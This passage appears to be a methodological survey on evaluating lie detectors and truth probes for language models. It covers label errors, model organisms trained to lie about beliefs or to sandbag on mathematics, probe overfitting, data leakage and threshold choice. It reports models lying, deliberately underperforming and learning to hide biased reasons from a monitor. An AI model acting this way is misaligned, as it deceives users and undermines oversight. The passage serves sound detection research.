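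Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to encounter these system prompts in real use. The larger and newer models generally found most MASK prompts unconvincing, and much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked to guess the job of whoever wrote a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these questions may have drawn the model's attention to the artificiality. The stage directions are better evidence that it treated the scene as fiction, because it wrote them without being asked about realism.

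Under Cooney and colleagues' definition, the agent's assurance is a lie if the model knew it was false, whatever the model intended. But on a strict reading, even a true line spoken by a character could be a known falsehood, because the model knows it isn't that character. It seems best to label role-played falsehoods and report results on them separately, so that readers who don't count them as lies can leave them out.

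A prompt can also change what the model believes, and therefore whether a false statement should be labelled a lie. This may have happened when Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", the model dropped the claim once it was told it could stop role-playing. The model may therefore believe a false statement about its identity under one prompt but only be pretending when it makes the same statement under another.

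Releasing the model from its role is a useful check. If it immediately returns to its usual answer, it probably had that answer available all along. If it doesn't, the prompt may have changed its belief, or the model may still be obeying the system prompt. Smith and colleagues think obedience is the less likely explanation for Gemini, because prompts that made the pretence obvious didn't have the same effect.

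### A truth score can follow the role

Using a truth probe to settle these cases is risky. If the probe still scores a statement as false while the model asserts it in character, the assertion looks like a lie, but playing the character can shift the probe's scores too. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to play a European scholar living in 1500, then tested them on falsehoods that people believed at the time. The models called 41% to 89% of these falsehoods true, compared with 3% to 6% without the role, and the truth-probe scores also shifted towards "true".

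A second part of the experiment makes it less certain that the role changed what the models believed. Ghosh removed the truth directions from the models' activations, which should have weakened the role's effect if the models were using those directions to choose their answers. The effect fell by only 0% to 13%. A probe read at the position of the answer correlated strongly with what the models said (0.82 to 0.94), yet it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The probe's score changed with the role, but the answers mostly depended on something other than what the probe measured. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes.

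So a researcher can't use a truth score to decide whether a statement made in character is a lie. It would also be circular to label answers with a direction and then test that direction on them.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that role-play changed truth scores much less. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin and compared falsehoods the character would have accepted, such as "the luminiferous aether transmits light", with falsehoods the character would have rejected, such as "the Sun orbits the Earth". Prompting changed what the models said but had little effect on their truth scores, and ordinary fine-tuning on a character had no more effect. With every method, however, the falsehoods the character would have accepted lost slightly less of their truth score than those the character would have rejected.

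In both experiments, then, roles affected truth scores, but by different amounts. The experiments used different roles and mostly different models, so it is not safe to assume that a truth score either stays fixed during role-play or always follows the character.

Some kinds of training have a larger effect. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad material, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly much more widely. These models scored some falsehoods about historical atrocities as considerably more true than before. When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", they stood by their misaligned claims about half the time, whereas a model fine-tuned to play Darwin mostly backed down about the aether. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that a model that contradicts itself in different contexts isn't necessarily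 lying, because it may have adopted different beliefs.

Challenging a claim is an easy way to check whether the model believes it. A model that retracts the claim probably didn't hold it firmly, but one that defends it may be either sincere or a determined liar. Half of the lying prompts in Varied Deception ask the model to be that determined.

### Ways round the labelling problems

Smith and colleagues consider several remedies and conclude that each is useful but none is enough. One remedy, already used in most work on lie detection, is to label known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. This makes examples much easier to collect and removes the need to prove that the model had a strategy. The researcher still has to show that the model believed the opposite of what it said, so roles and changed beliefs remain a problem.

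Another option is to study agents in more natural settings. When a chatbot contradicts itself, there may be no independent evidence of which statement it believes. Agents also act, and their actions can contradict their statements. But behaviour in natural settings has more possible explanations. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It could have been deliberately hiding its reasons or have just picked up a biased way of writing.

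Researchers can also try to train a known belief into a model, for example by fine-tuning it on invented documents that present a claim as true. This often fails when the claim is implausible, so they must still establish whether the model believes it.

A game that rewards lying could test a lie detector without labels for single statements. If the detector helps, a player who has it should win more than half the games against an equally good player who doesn't. This is an attractive test of usefulness, but it doesn't measure recall or precision. In a game such as Werewolf, where one side has to lie to survive, the detector might also succeed by recognising which side a player is on.

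Smith and colleagues argue that without labelled examples of complex deception, nobody can check whether a detector built on simple lies also works on complex ones. They don't rule out that it might.

The remaining evidence is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If the model writes there that it knows the truth and plans to deny it, the label is hard to dispute. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models but see two drawbacks. The method labels a lie as honest if the model never mentions it in its reasoning. And because every labelled lie comes with text about lying, a detector may do well just by responding to that text.

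### Belief checks for trained liars

Cooney and colleagues used written reasoning as their main evidence of belief and added a further check. Using Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, they trained 13 model organisms with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. Some secretly assume that the user is male or female, some invent citations about AI safety, and some deliberately underperform on mathematics questions in English.

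For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt that told the model what to do and what to deny. They collected its answers to about 2,000 questions written for the purpose, mixed with ordinary trivia, and had a second model edit the answers lightly for consistency. They discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the remaining answers, so that it would behave this way without instructions.

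The test set for the Gender Secret models has 78 questions about the user's gender, which the model knows but claims not to know. Another 80 questions have the same form but are about things it really doesn't know, such as the user's age or hair colour. "I don't know your gender" is therefore a lie, while "I don't know your hair colour" is honest. Because these answers are so similar, they make a better comparison than lies and unrelated honest answers would.

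A weakness of this method is that a model may have learned to write "the user is female" without believing it more generally, because the training examples included the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues therefore gave the Gender Secret models new tasks that required the belief without asking about it, such as translating sentences whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. On average, the Qwen 3.6 models assumed the trained gender in 78% of cases and the Qwen 3.5 models in 60%.

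Earlier Gender Secret models did worse on the same tasks. The male version from Liars' Bench assumed the user was male 49% of the time, and the original female model, from a different group, assumed the wrong gender 23% of the time. Many languages use masculine forms by default, so a male version may get some of its score without any belief about the user. A female version is therefore probably the harder test.

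With a score of 78%, the other 22% of denials may also be dishonest, because a model can do some of these tasks acceptably without using what it believes about the user's gender. The score is fairly strong evidence that the belief extends beyond the training questions, but the model might not have the belief in mind every time it denies having it. The evidence is stronger for the models that underperform at mathematics. The plan to underperform appeared in their reasoning on 94% of new problems, including one disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle.

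Many other trained liars have had weaker checks. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found three whose makers had confirmed only the behaviour. One of these makers wrote that their models probably didn't think of themselves as underperforming on purpose. Other makers took more care, for instance by keeping a secret word out of the training data and showing that the model's hints still pointed to it. Even then, the model might have learned a pattern of hints without representing the word.

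A model's self-reports can be badly unreliable. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many of these organisms, confessed to behaviours it didn't have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, even without any special training. The two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Labels based on Llama's confessions would therefore contain many errors.

Writing the start of the model's reply is another way to draw out a belief, but it can also create one. Cooney and colleagues think a neutral opening such as "The answer is" probably doesn't change the belief, but an opening that gives away part of the answer may.

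All of these checks are circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, a researcher has to detect the lie in some other way. A test set can therefore contain only lies that at least one method has already detected, and those may be easier to detect than lies that leave no evidence. Checking belief through written reasoning favours detectors that use that reasoning, but it may also favour other detectors if models that write down their beliefs represent them more clearly.

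The circularity matters less if the detector is only meant to help auditors find misbehaviour, since it may be enough to show that the model misbehaved, whatever it believed. The circularity can't be avoided for a claim such as "this model does not believe that it has a hidden goal", because that claim requires evidence about belief.

### Auditing the labels

Poor questions can produce bad labels even when the labelling procedure is sensible. The harm-pressure questions in Liars' Bench come from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The benchmark labels a wrong answer a lie if the model gives it when the prompt suggests that a correct answer would do harm, but answers the same question correctly under several harmless phrasings.

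Smith and colleagues looked at an earlier version in which the user announced a plan to build a bioweapon and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the plan. It seems to have been looking for a way to refuse while obeying the instruction to answer with a letter. A model that was trying to fool the user wouldn't have added the explanation. (The benchmark's makers have since toned the prompt down.)

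Cooney and colleagues audited the questions with a model trained to help without refusing. It flagged 20% of the WMDP questions as having a wrong listed answer, 8% as ambiguous or having several correct answers, and 2% as having no correct answer. Manual spot checks suggested a similarly high error rate. The team then used such a model to check the listed answers behind the Llama 3.3 70B samples in Liars' Bench. Its results conflicted with 13% of the honest labels and 34% of the lie labels.

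One likely reason for the difference is that models change their answers more often when a question is ambiguous, and each change away from the listed answer can look like a lie. But a disagreement does not necessarily mean the label is wrong. The auditing model can make mistakes, and it judged whether the listed answer was correct, while the label depends on what the subject model believed. If Llama sincerely believes a wrong answer and gives a different one under pressure, it may be lying even if the new answer is right.

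Such problems vary across datasets of this type. In a separately generated version for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the audit flagged only one label as outright wrong, and Cooney and colleagues judged that label correct. The audit also flagged 15 questions as possibly ambiguous.

A dataset can also label a reply honest when it contains lies. In a MASK scenario about a church with a rodent infestation, a visitor asks whether the staff know of any rodents. The model admits that they do but invents reassuring details, such as that the animals stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK labels the reply honest because it checks only whether the model lied about the staff's knowledge. When Smith and colleagues had a model judge whole transcripts, it often found lies in replies that MASK had labelled honest.

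### What bad labels do to measured recall

Suppose that a share e of the answers labelled as lies are really honest. Let r be the detector's true recall and f its false positive rate. Among the labelled lies, the share 1 − e are real lies, and the detector flags a fraction r of them. The share e are honest answers, and it flags a fraction f of those. So

measured recall = (1 − e)r + ef

Take a detector with a true recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.01, and suppose for illustration that every disagreement in the harm-pressure audit was a label error, so that e = 0.34. Then

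measured recall = 0.66 × 0.95 + 0.34 × 0.01 ≈ 0.63

An excellent detector would appear to miss more than a third of the lies, since even a perfect one, with r = 1 and f = 0, would have a measured recall of only 0.66. The true value of e for those questions is unknown, so 0.34 is not a reliable correction for published results.

Mislabelling also lowers the measured AUROC. If honest answers mislabelled as lies score like other honest answers, each has an even chance of scoring above a randomly chosen honest answer, so the measured AUROC is (1 − e) × true AUROC + e/2. With e = 0.34, a true AUROC of 0.97 would be measured as 0.81.

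Lies mislabeled as honest answers inflate the measured false positive rate. If they make up a share h of the honest labels, the measured rate is (1 − h)f + hr, where f is the true false positive rate and r is the recall. With h = 0.02, the same detector's false positive rate would measure 0.029 instead of 0.01. Even a few mislabeled lies therefore matter when the target false positive rate is very low.

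These formulas assume that the detector flags a mislabelled answer as often as any other answer of its true kind. That may not hold, because the honest answers mislabelled as lies come from the same prompts as the real lies. A poor detector that responds only to the harmful framing, and flags 90% of all answers given under it, would have a measured recall of about 0.90 however many labels were wrong. That is higher than the excellent detector's 0.63.

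## Keeping the prompts that found the direction out of the test

Even with correct labels, the test is misleading if it scores the same answers that produced the direction. A difference of means always separates its own examples to some extent. With a wide residual stream and a few hundred prompts, it can separate them perfectly even when there is no real difference between the two groups.

### Why a direction separates random data

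Suppose a researcher generates vectors of pure noise, labels n of them "lie" and another n "honest", and computes the difference of means. Each vector has d entries, all independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. There is nothing to detect, so a fair test should give an AUROC of about 0.5. Scoring the same vectors gives a very different result, for the following reasons:

1. Averaging n independent draws divides their variance by n, so each entry of a class mean has variance 1/n.
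2. Subtracting one independent average from another adds their variances, so each entry of the difference has variance 2/n.
3. The squared length of the difference is the sum of its d squared entries. Each of these averages 2/n, so the sum is about 2d/n and the length is about √(2d/n).
4. The direction w is the difference divided by its own length. Projecting the difference onto w gives back that length, so the mean scores of the two classes are √(2d/n) apart.
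5. Within each class, the scores still have a standard deviation of about 1, because the way a vector deviates from its class mean is unrelated to where the two means happened to fall.

The classes therefore differ by about √(2d/n) standard deviations along the fitted direction. Putting this gap into the earlier bell-curve formula gives an AUROC of Φ(√(2d/n) / √2) = Φ(√(d/n)).

| Dimensions (d) | Examples per class (n) | Gap in standard deviations | AUROC on the fitting data | Expected AUROC on new data |
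| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,192 | 100 | 12.8 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.5 |

The first row uses the width of Llama 3.3 70B's residual stream.

The separation arises because each example contributes to its own class mean. A vector labelled "lie" makes up 1/n of the lie mean, so its dot product with the difference between the means includes its own squared length divided by n, which is about d/n. For a vector labelled "honest", this term is about −d/n, because the honest mean is subtracted. A new vector contributed to neither mean, so its expected dot product is the same whatever its label.

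Collecting more examples shrinks the effect only slowly. With 8,192 dimensions, it would take more than 500,000 examples per class to bring the AUROC on the fitting data down to 0.55.

Real activations vary much more along some axes than others, so d should be the effective number of dimensions and not the number of entries. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along the D principal axes, then

d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

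This equals D when all the variances are equal and is smaller otherwise. If 10 of 8,192 axes have variance 100 and the rest have variance 1, the effective number is about 780. With 100 examples per class, that still gives an AUROC of 0.997 on pure noise.

The same noise also weakens a direction that captures a real difference. Suppose that lies and honest answers truly differ by 2 standard deviations, with d = 200 and n = 100. The real difference has a squared length of 4 and noise adds another 4, so the gap on the fitting data is √8, or 2.8, and the AUROC is 0.98. On new data, only the real part of the direction separates lies from honest answers, so the gap falls to 4/√8, or 1.4, and the AUROC to 0.84. A noise-free direction would score 0.92. With d = 8,192, the AUROC on new data is 0.59, although the fitting data still look perfectly separated.

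Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, demonstrated the effect with 50 vectors per class, all drawn from one 1,000-dimensional bell curve. A linear classifier separated the two classes clearly. They then shuffled the labels and refitted the classifier, which separated the shuffled classes about as well. Anyone who has only the fitting data can easily run the same check. If shuffled labels give a similar gap, the original gap is no evidence of a real difference.

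Hai and Li (2026) measured this inflation in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*. With 300 vectors of 768 entries and no true separation, the usual estimate was 3.24 standard deviations, close to the 3.2 that the formula above gives for 150 vectors per class. They reduced the estimate to 0.50 by computing the difference separately on each half of the data and multiplying the two results, so that the noise was no longer multiplied by itself.

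A strong correction for spread can fit noise even more closely, so that every training example in a class gets the same score. Statisticians call this data piling. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) notes that the direction that puts the training piles furthest apart generalises poorly.

The expected AUROC of 0.5 on new data is an average, and a single test will miss it by some amount. For independent examples and a direction with no real signal, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC is

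√((L + H + 1) / (12 × L × H))

where L is the number of lies and H the number of honest answers. With 100 of each, this is 0.04, so most tests will fall between 0.42 and 0.58.

On real activations, the AUROCs of random directions can fall much further from 0.5. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B biographies containing an altered year, then compared 108 claims in which the model restored the true year with 62 in which it copied the false one. At the last layer, 95% of random directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91. An AUROC of 0.85 on a small, uniform test set is therefore weak evidence that a direction detects lies, even if the test excludes the prompts used to find it.

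### Leaks that survive a random split

Contrast prompts come in pairs, so shuffling the examples and setting some aside doesn't keep the test data separate from the fitting data. In a random 80/20 split, about four in five test examples have their partner in the fitting data. Yen trained a classifier on such pairs and got an accuracy of 0.244 at one layer, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Each test example was nearly a copy of a training example with the opposite label, so the classifier tended to give it the wrong label. Keeping both members of each pair on the same side of the split raised the accuracy to 0.56.

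If the near-copies have the same label, they make the test score too high instead. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, ran a control with two models fine-tuned on random splits of data unrelated to honesty. The probe should have scored close to chance, but its AUROC was near 1.0 because identical activation vectors were in both the training and the test folds. Putting all copies of a vector in the same fold removed the leak.

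Such leaks don't always matter. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports the AUROC of an error-detecting probe with and without grouping the variants of each problem, and the two values agreed to within 0.003 for each of five models. Grouping is still worth doing, because it takes little extra work and nobody can know in advance whether a leak will matter.

Shared templates are harder to spot because the questions themselves are new. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a lie probe on one subject, such as geography, and tested it on two others. The AUROC was 1.000 for all six combinations of training and test subject. But every lie came from a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer came from a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. Splitting by subject couldn't reveal this, because every subject used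 the same templates.

A system prompt can cause the same problem. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the Did-You-Lie probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Its AUROC was 0.901 when the model gave honest answers under a plain assistant prompt and false ones under persona prompts, but fell to 0.328 when both kinds of answer were given under the persona prompt. The wording of a prompt can distort a detector's scores in other ways, which need controls as well as a careful split.

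*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) suggests how much a probe's score can depend on prompts shared between training and test. A probe that told honest instructions from deceptive ones had an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000 when test examples came from the same rounds of a game as training examples, and 0.66 to 0.95 when the rounds and wordings were new. Overlap may not account for the whole drop, because the stricter split also left 1,260 fitting examples instead of 2,100, and three wordings instead of five.

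### Choices made on the test results

Choosing a layer, a sign or a way of pooling tokens by its test score leaks test information into the detector, even when the test shares no examples with the prompts that found the direction. If 20 independent options are all no better than chance, and the test has 100 lies and 100 honest answers, the best option will have an average AUROC of about 0.58, or 0.59 if the tester can also flip signs. With only 20 lies and 20 honest answers, the average rises to about 0.67 even without flipping. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so 20 real layers usually count as fewer than 20 independent options.

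*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measures this inflation for models of brain recordings. Choosing a layer on separate validation data instead of the test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer appeared to beat the model's output only because the layer had been chosen on the test data. In contrast, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports almost no inflation from tuning a probe for correct answers (0.005 in one model and −0.026 in another).

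The risk is greater when results change sharply from layer to layer. On Yen's comparison of restored and copied years, the trained probe scored 0.53 at layer 22 and 0.98 at layer 28. Someone who chose the layer after seeing these scores could report either a failure or a near-perfect detector.

Choosing on separate data works only if better options score higher on that data. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose a layer of Llama-3.1-8B by cross-validation on the training prompts, keeping each pair together. Every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996, and layers 12 and 13 both had exactly 1.000. They had decided to break ties by taking the earliest layer, so they chose layer 12. The procedure was fair, but it gave little reason to think that layer 12 would be the best at detecting other lies.

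Von Klinski and colleagues had a worse version of this problem with two of their probes. Choosing the layers with held-out examples of the same kind as the training data would have given layers 4 and 5, which are very early in an 80-layer model. They instead used a separate set of role-played deception, which gave layers 22 and 36. The data used to choose a layer should therefore be a different kind from the data that produced the direction, and the test data should differ from both.

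### A four-way split

A clean test needs four separate sets of answers, one each for finding the direction, choosing how to read it, setting a threshold and measuring the result. Answers used in one step can't be reused in a later one.

| Part | What the tester does with it | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find | Computes the direction and fixes its sign | Lies and honest answers |
| Select | Chooses the layer, the tokens, the pooling and any correction for spread | Lies and honest answers |
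| Calibrate | Sets the threshold | Honest answers only |
| Test | Measures AUROC, recall and the false positive rate, once | Lies and honest answers |

The tester should assign answers to these parts in whole groups rather than one by one. All versions of a question should go in the same part, including paraphrases and both the honest and lying answers. So should all answers that share a prompt template or a motive for lying, such as obeying an instruction or hiding a mistake. Otherwise the test may show only that the detector works on motives used to build it.

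For example, a researcher with 1,200 questions might use 600 to find the direction, with lies told on instruction and in role-play. Another 200 could be used for selection, with lies told under social pressure, and 200 more for calibration, all answered honestly in the kind of conversation the detector will monitor. The last 200 would form the test, with lies told for money or to hide a mistake, and with templates that appear in none of the other sets.

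It is best to make these assignments before generating any answers, to avoid having to discard many of them later. If someone has already asked the same 400 questions under each of 16 templates, they have 6,400 answers. If they then divide both the questions and the templates into four equal groups and drop every answer whose question and template belong to different groups, only 1,600 remain.

A second test group with new questions but familiar motives is also useful. If the detector catches those lies but misses the ones with new motives, the tester knows that detection depends on the motive. Reporting only a combined figure would hide this difference.

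When there is too little data for a separate selection part, the tester can use nested cross-validation. The tester holds out some groups, chooses the layer by cross-validation among the rest, scores the held-out groups, and repeats with different groups held out. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes 50 such rounds with 444 programming tasks. The procedure chose layer 30 in 16 rounds, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. The average score measures the whole procedure, including its choice of layer, rather than any one direction that someone could deploy.

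Someone who uses a ready-made steering vector still needs this split. The prompts used to find the vector belong to the "find" part, and any steering experiments that helped to choose it count as selection. If the vector's makers didn't publish their prompts, it is safest to write new test questions and templates, because the tester can't check existing ones for overlap.

### New examples of the old kind

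Test results can be misleading even when no questions are shared with the prompts that found the direction, if every test example follows the same pattern as those prompts. Bajwa and Poesio found their deception direction by giving the model the same unfinished true statement under two system prompts, one describing an honest assistant and the other a deceptive one. On held-out statements, three of their five probes had an AUROC of 1.000. On role-play scenarios in which the honest and deceptive answers differed in content, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.706.

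Nobody lied in the training data, because the statement stopped before it could become true or false. The direction may have reflected which system prompt the model had read, and new statements under the same two prompts would not reveal that. A separate collection of deception scenarios gave up to 0.992, but it too put identical answers under different system prompts. (An earlier probe reached 0.964 on the role-play scenarios with a 70-billion-parameter model, so the small model may also explain part of the drop.)

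Jayabahu studied an extreme version of this problem with a simple game. The system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial.

| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
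| --- | --- | --- |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher fits a probe for the true bit using only ally trials, fitting it to the prescribed answer would produce the same probe, because the two labels are identical on those trials. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing the probe on held-out ally trials can't show which of the two it tracks. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the true bit and the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

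The probes in this experiment read only the bit, so detecting a lie would require comparing the bit a probe reads with the model's answer.

Jayabahu fitted one set of probes on ally trials and another on both kinds of trial, then tested both sets on the same held-out rival trials. These are the AUROCs for the true bit at the final layer:

| Model | Share of rival trials with a false answer | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
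| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward, three runs | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 1.000 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to lie to rivals | 0.937 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gives rivals one fixed answer | 0.465 | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, gives rivals one fixed answer | 0.535 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.006 means the first probe ranked nearly every pair backwards, so it was still responding to something closely related to the true bit. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial read the bit perfectly from the same activations, so the low score isn't evidence that the Gemma model had learned to hide or discard the truth. Flipping the first probe's sign wouldn't fix the problem, because the flipped probe would presumably misread the ally trials.

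The second probe was fitted on 700 examples and the first on about 350, and only the second probe's examples included rival trials labelled with the truth. The result shows that a linear probe could still recover the bit. Because Jayabahu did not run a version with equal amounts of data, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

In the two models that gave rivals a fixed answer, the probes fitted on ally data mostly tracked the true bit, even though that data had the same ambiguity. A probe can therefore work despite perfect aliasing, but the researcher can't tell from the fitting data whether it will.

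### Refitted and frozen probes

A researcher who compares several prompts or versions of a model can fit a new probe for each or use one frozen probe throughout. Jayabahu tried both with 14 variants of a system prompt that told Llama-3.1-8B how to treat rivals. A single probe fitted under a fifteenth wording had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on rival trials. Probes refitted for each variant had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the same trials, so the low scores among them are weak evidence that some wordings had reversed how the model represents the truth.

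The largest disagreement between the probes came from one prompt. Both had an accuracy of 1.000 on held-out ally trials, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. The validation didn't reveal this disagreement because its examples, though new, were all ally trials, on which the two readings agree.

A frozen probe is sometimes the worse choice. In another version of the game, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, probes frozen from the original game scored as low as 0.282 with the reward-trained Gemma model, while refitted ones reached 1.000. A frozen probe can fail because the information has moved to another direction, and a refitted probe's score can change because of either the probe or the activations. Jayabahu recommends reporting results for both kinds of probe before drawing conclusions about what changed inside the model.

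### Finding the ambiguity in ordinary contrast prompts

The usual honest and deceptive instructions create much the same problem. If a model always obeys them, "the prompt asked for a lie" and "the model lied" are the same label. With equal numbers of both instructions, Jayabahu's formula gives the share of examples on which the two labels agree:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lie rate under honest instructions) + lie rate under deceptive instructions]

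In one test, Llama-3.1-8B gave false answers 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so labels based on the instruction matched labels based on the answer's truth in 78.5% of examples. For a Gemma model that followed the instruction every time, they matched in 100%. When the labels match in 95% of examples, a researcher needs about 500 examples to get 25 where they differ.

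Truthful answers to prompts with an instruction to lie are therefore worth keeping, because a detector that responds only to the instruction will wrongly flag them. Some belong in the "find" part, where they make the two labels differ, and others belong in the test.

Jayabahu used such answers to check whether instruction-trained probes ranked actual lies above truthful answers when the prompt asked for a lie. Each probe was trained on four prompt wordings and tested on a fifth. Only two wordings produced at least 25 lies and 25 truthful answers, and their final-layer AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080. The two results come from different probes as well as different wordings, but neither suggests a usable lie detector.

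### How far the game's results carry

The most serious limitation is that the system prompt states the secret bit. The successful probe may have read a leftover copy of that text, in which case its success would be little evidence of what the model believes. The version with two numbers offers some evidence against simple copying. In that version, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas a probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. But the models in that version lied to rivals only part of the time, and three attempts to train a model to lie reliably on it by reward failed.

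The main experiments also use one game with one-letter answers, so they don't show how often perfect aliasing causes trouble in long conversations. Jayabahu did not keep exact counts of the examples in each test class, so proper intervals can't be calculated for the main results. A model also doesn't necessarily use a bit that can be read from its activations. Adding the successful direction to the reward-trained Gemma model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The argument about identical labels doesn't depend on these experimental details and applies whenever two labels agree on every example in the fitting data.

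### When there are no labelled lies

Someone monitoring a model can't fit a probe on its lies if nobody has caught it lying yet, and Jayabahu offers no way to identify a truth probe then. Honest answers can still remove some of the false associations. Varying the letters or formats that stand for each answer keeps the direction from tracking a particular symbol, and truthful answers to prompts that ask for lies separate honesty from obedience.

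Separating what a model believes from what it is about to say requires lies, because the two agree in every honest answer, including honest mistakes. In place of the model's own lies, testers can use lies told on instruction or by model organisms. They can leave each motive for lying out of the prompts used to find the direction, one at a time, and measure how well the detector catches lies with that motive. These results are evidence about known motives, but the model's own lies may have a different one.

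A tester can measure the false positive rate directly on the monitored model because this requires only honest answers. Recall on that model's own lies remains unknown, and the tester should report it as unknown instead of quoting the recall on the substitutes. If the score drops below chance on a new kind of conversation, the tester should keep the direction and its sign fixed. The tester should then look for other labels that coincided with honesty in the fitting data before concluding that the model has stopped representing the truth.

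## Choosing the threshold

A tester can put the threshold halfway between the average honest score and the average lie score, or wherever balanced accuracy is highest. The tester can also fix the share of honest answers that the detector may flag, or weight each kind of error by its harm and pick the threshold with the lowest expected harm. These rules can produce very different detectors from the same scores. All except the fixed-share rule also need labelled lies, which have to come from the selection data.

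### Twenty scores

Suppose ten honest answers and ten lies get these scores:

honest: −1.2, −0.9, −0.7, −0.4, −0.2, 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.1

lies: −0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7, 2.0

The lie has the higher score in 85 of the 100 pairs of one lie and one honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.85. These are the other measures at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
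| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.35 | 10 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.625 | 0.7 |
| 0.35 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.15 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Half of these answers are lies. The precision of the two lower thresholds would be much worse if lies were rare.

### Halfway between the means

The honest answers score −0.13 on average and the lies 0.88, so the midpoint is 0.375. A threshold of 0.375 flags the same answers as 0.35. Using the midpoint is convenient when the direction is a difference of means, because anyone who has computed the direction already has both averages.

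With the midpoint as the threshold, an answer is classified as a lie if its score is closer to the average lie than to the average honest answer. This works well if both groups are equally spread out. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used a difference of means to score whether texts comply with written rules, and found that the two groups in their data were not equally spread out. To see how this can affect the results, suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for honest answers, and mean 4 and standard deviation 3 for lies. The midpoint is 2, which gives a false positive rate of 2% and a recall of 75%. If the standard deviations are swapped, the same midpoint gives a false positive rate of 25% and a recall of 98%. The AUROC is 0.90 in both cases.

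Averages are also sensitive to extreme scores. If the highest lie in the example scored 12.0 instead of 2.0, the midpoint would move to 0.875 and recall would drop from 0.8 to 0.5, although the ranking of the answers would not change.

If the averages come from the same answers used to compute the direction, noise pushes them apart. With equal numbers of lies and honest answers, both averages move about equally far, so the midpoint stays roughly where it should be. With far fewer lies, the lie average moves further and the midpoint ends up too high. The rule's main weakness, though, is that it depends on the average score of the lies in the contrast prompts. If those lies score higher than the ones the detector is used on, the threshold will be too high.

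### The best balanced accuracy

Under this rule, a tester tries every possible threshold on labelled lies and honest answers and keeps the one with the highest balanced accuracy. The rule requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. In the example, two separate ranges of thresholds reach the maximum of 0.8. Thresholds from 0.3 up to 0.4 catch eight lies with two false alarms, and those from 0.1 up to 0.2 catch nine with three. Between those ranges, balanced accuracy is 0.75. With so few answers, a single score can decide which range has the higher balanced accuracy. The maximum also overstates how well the threshold would do on new answers, just as a layer's test score does when a tester uses it to pick the layer.

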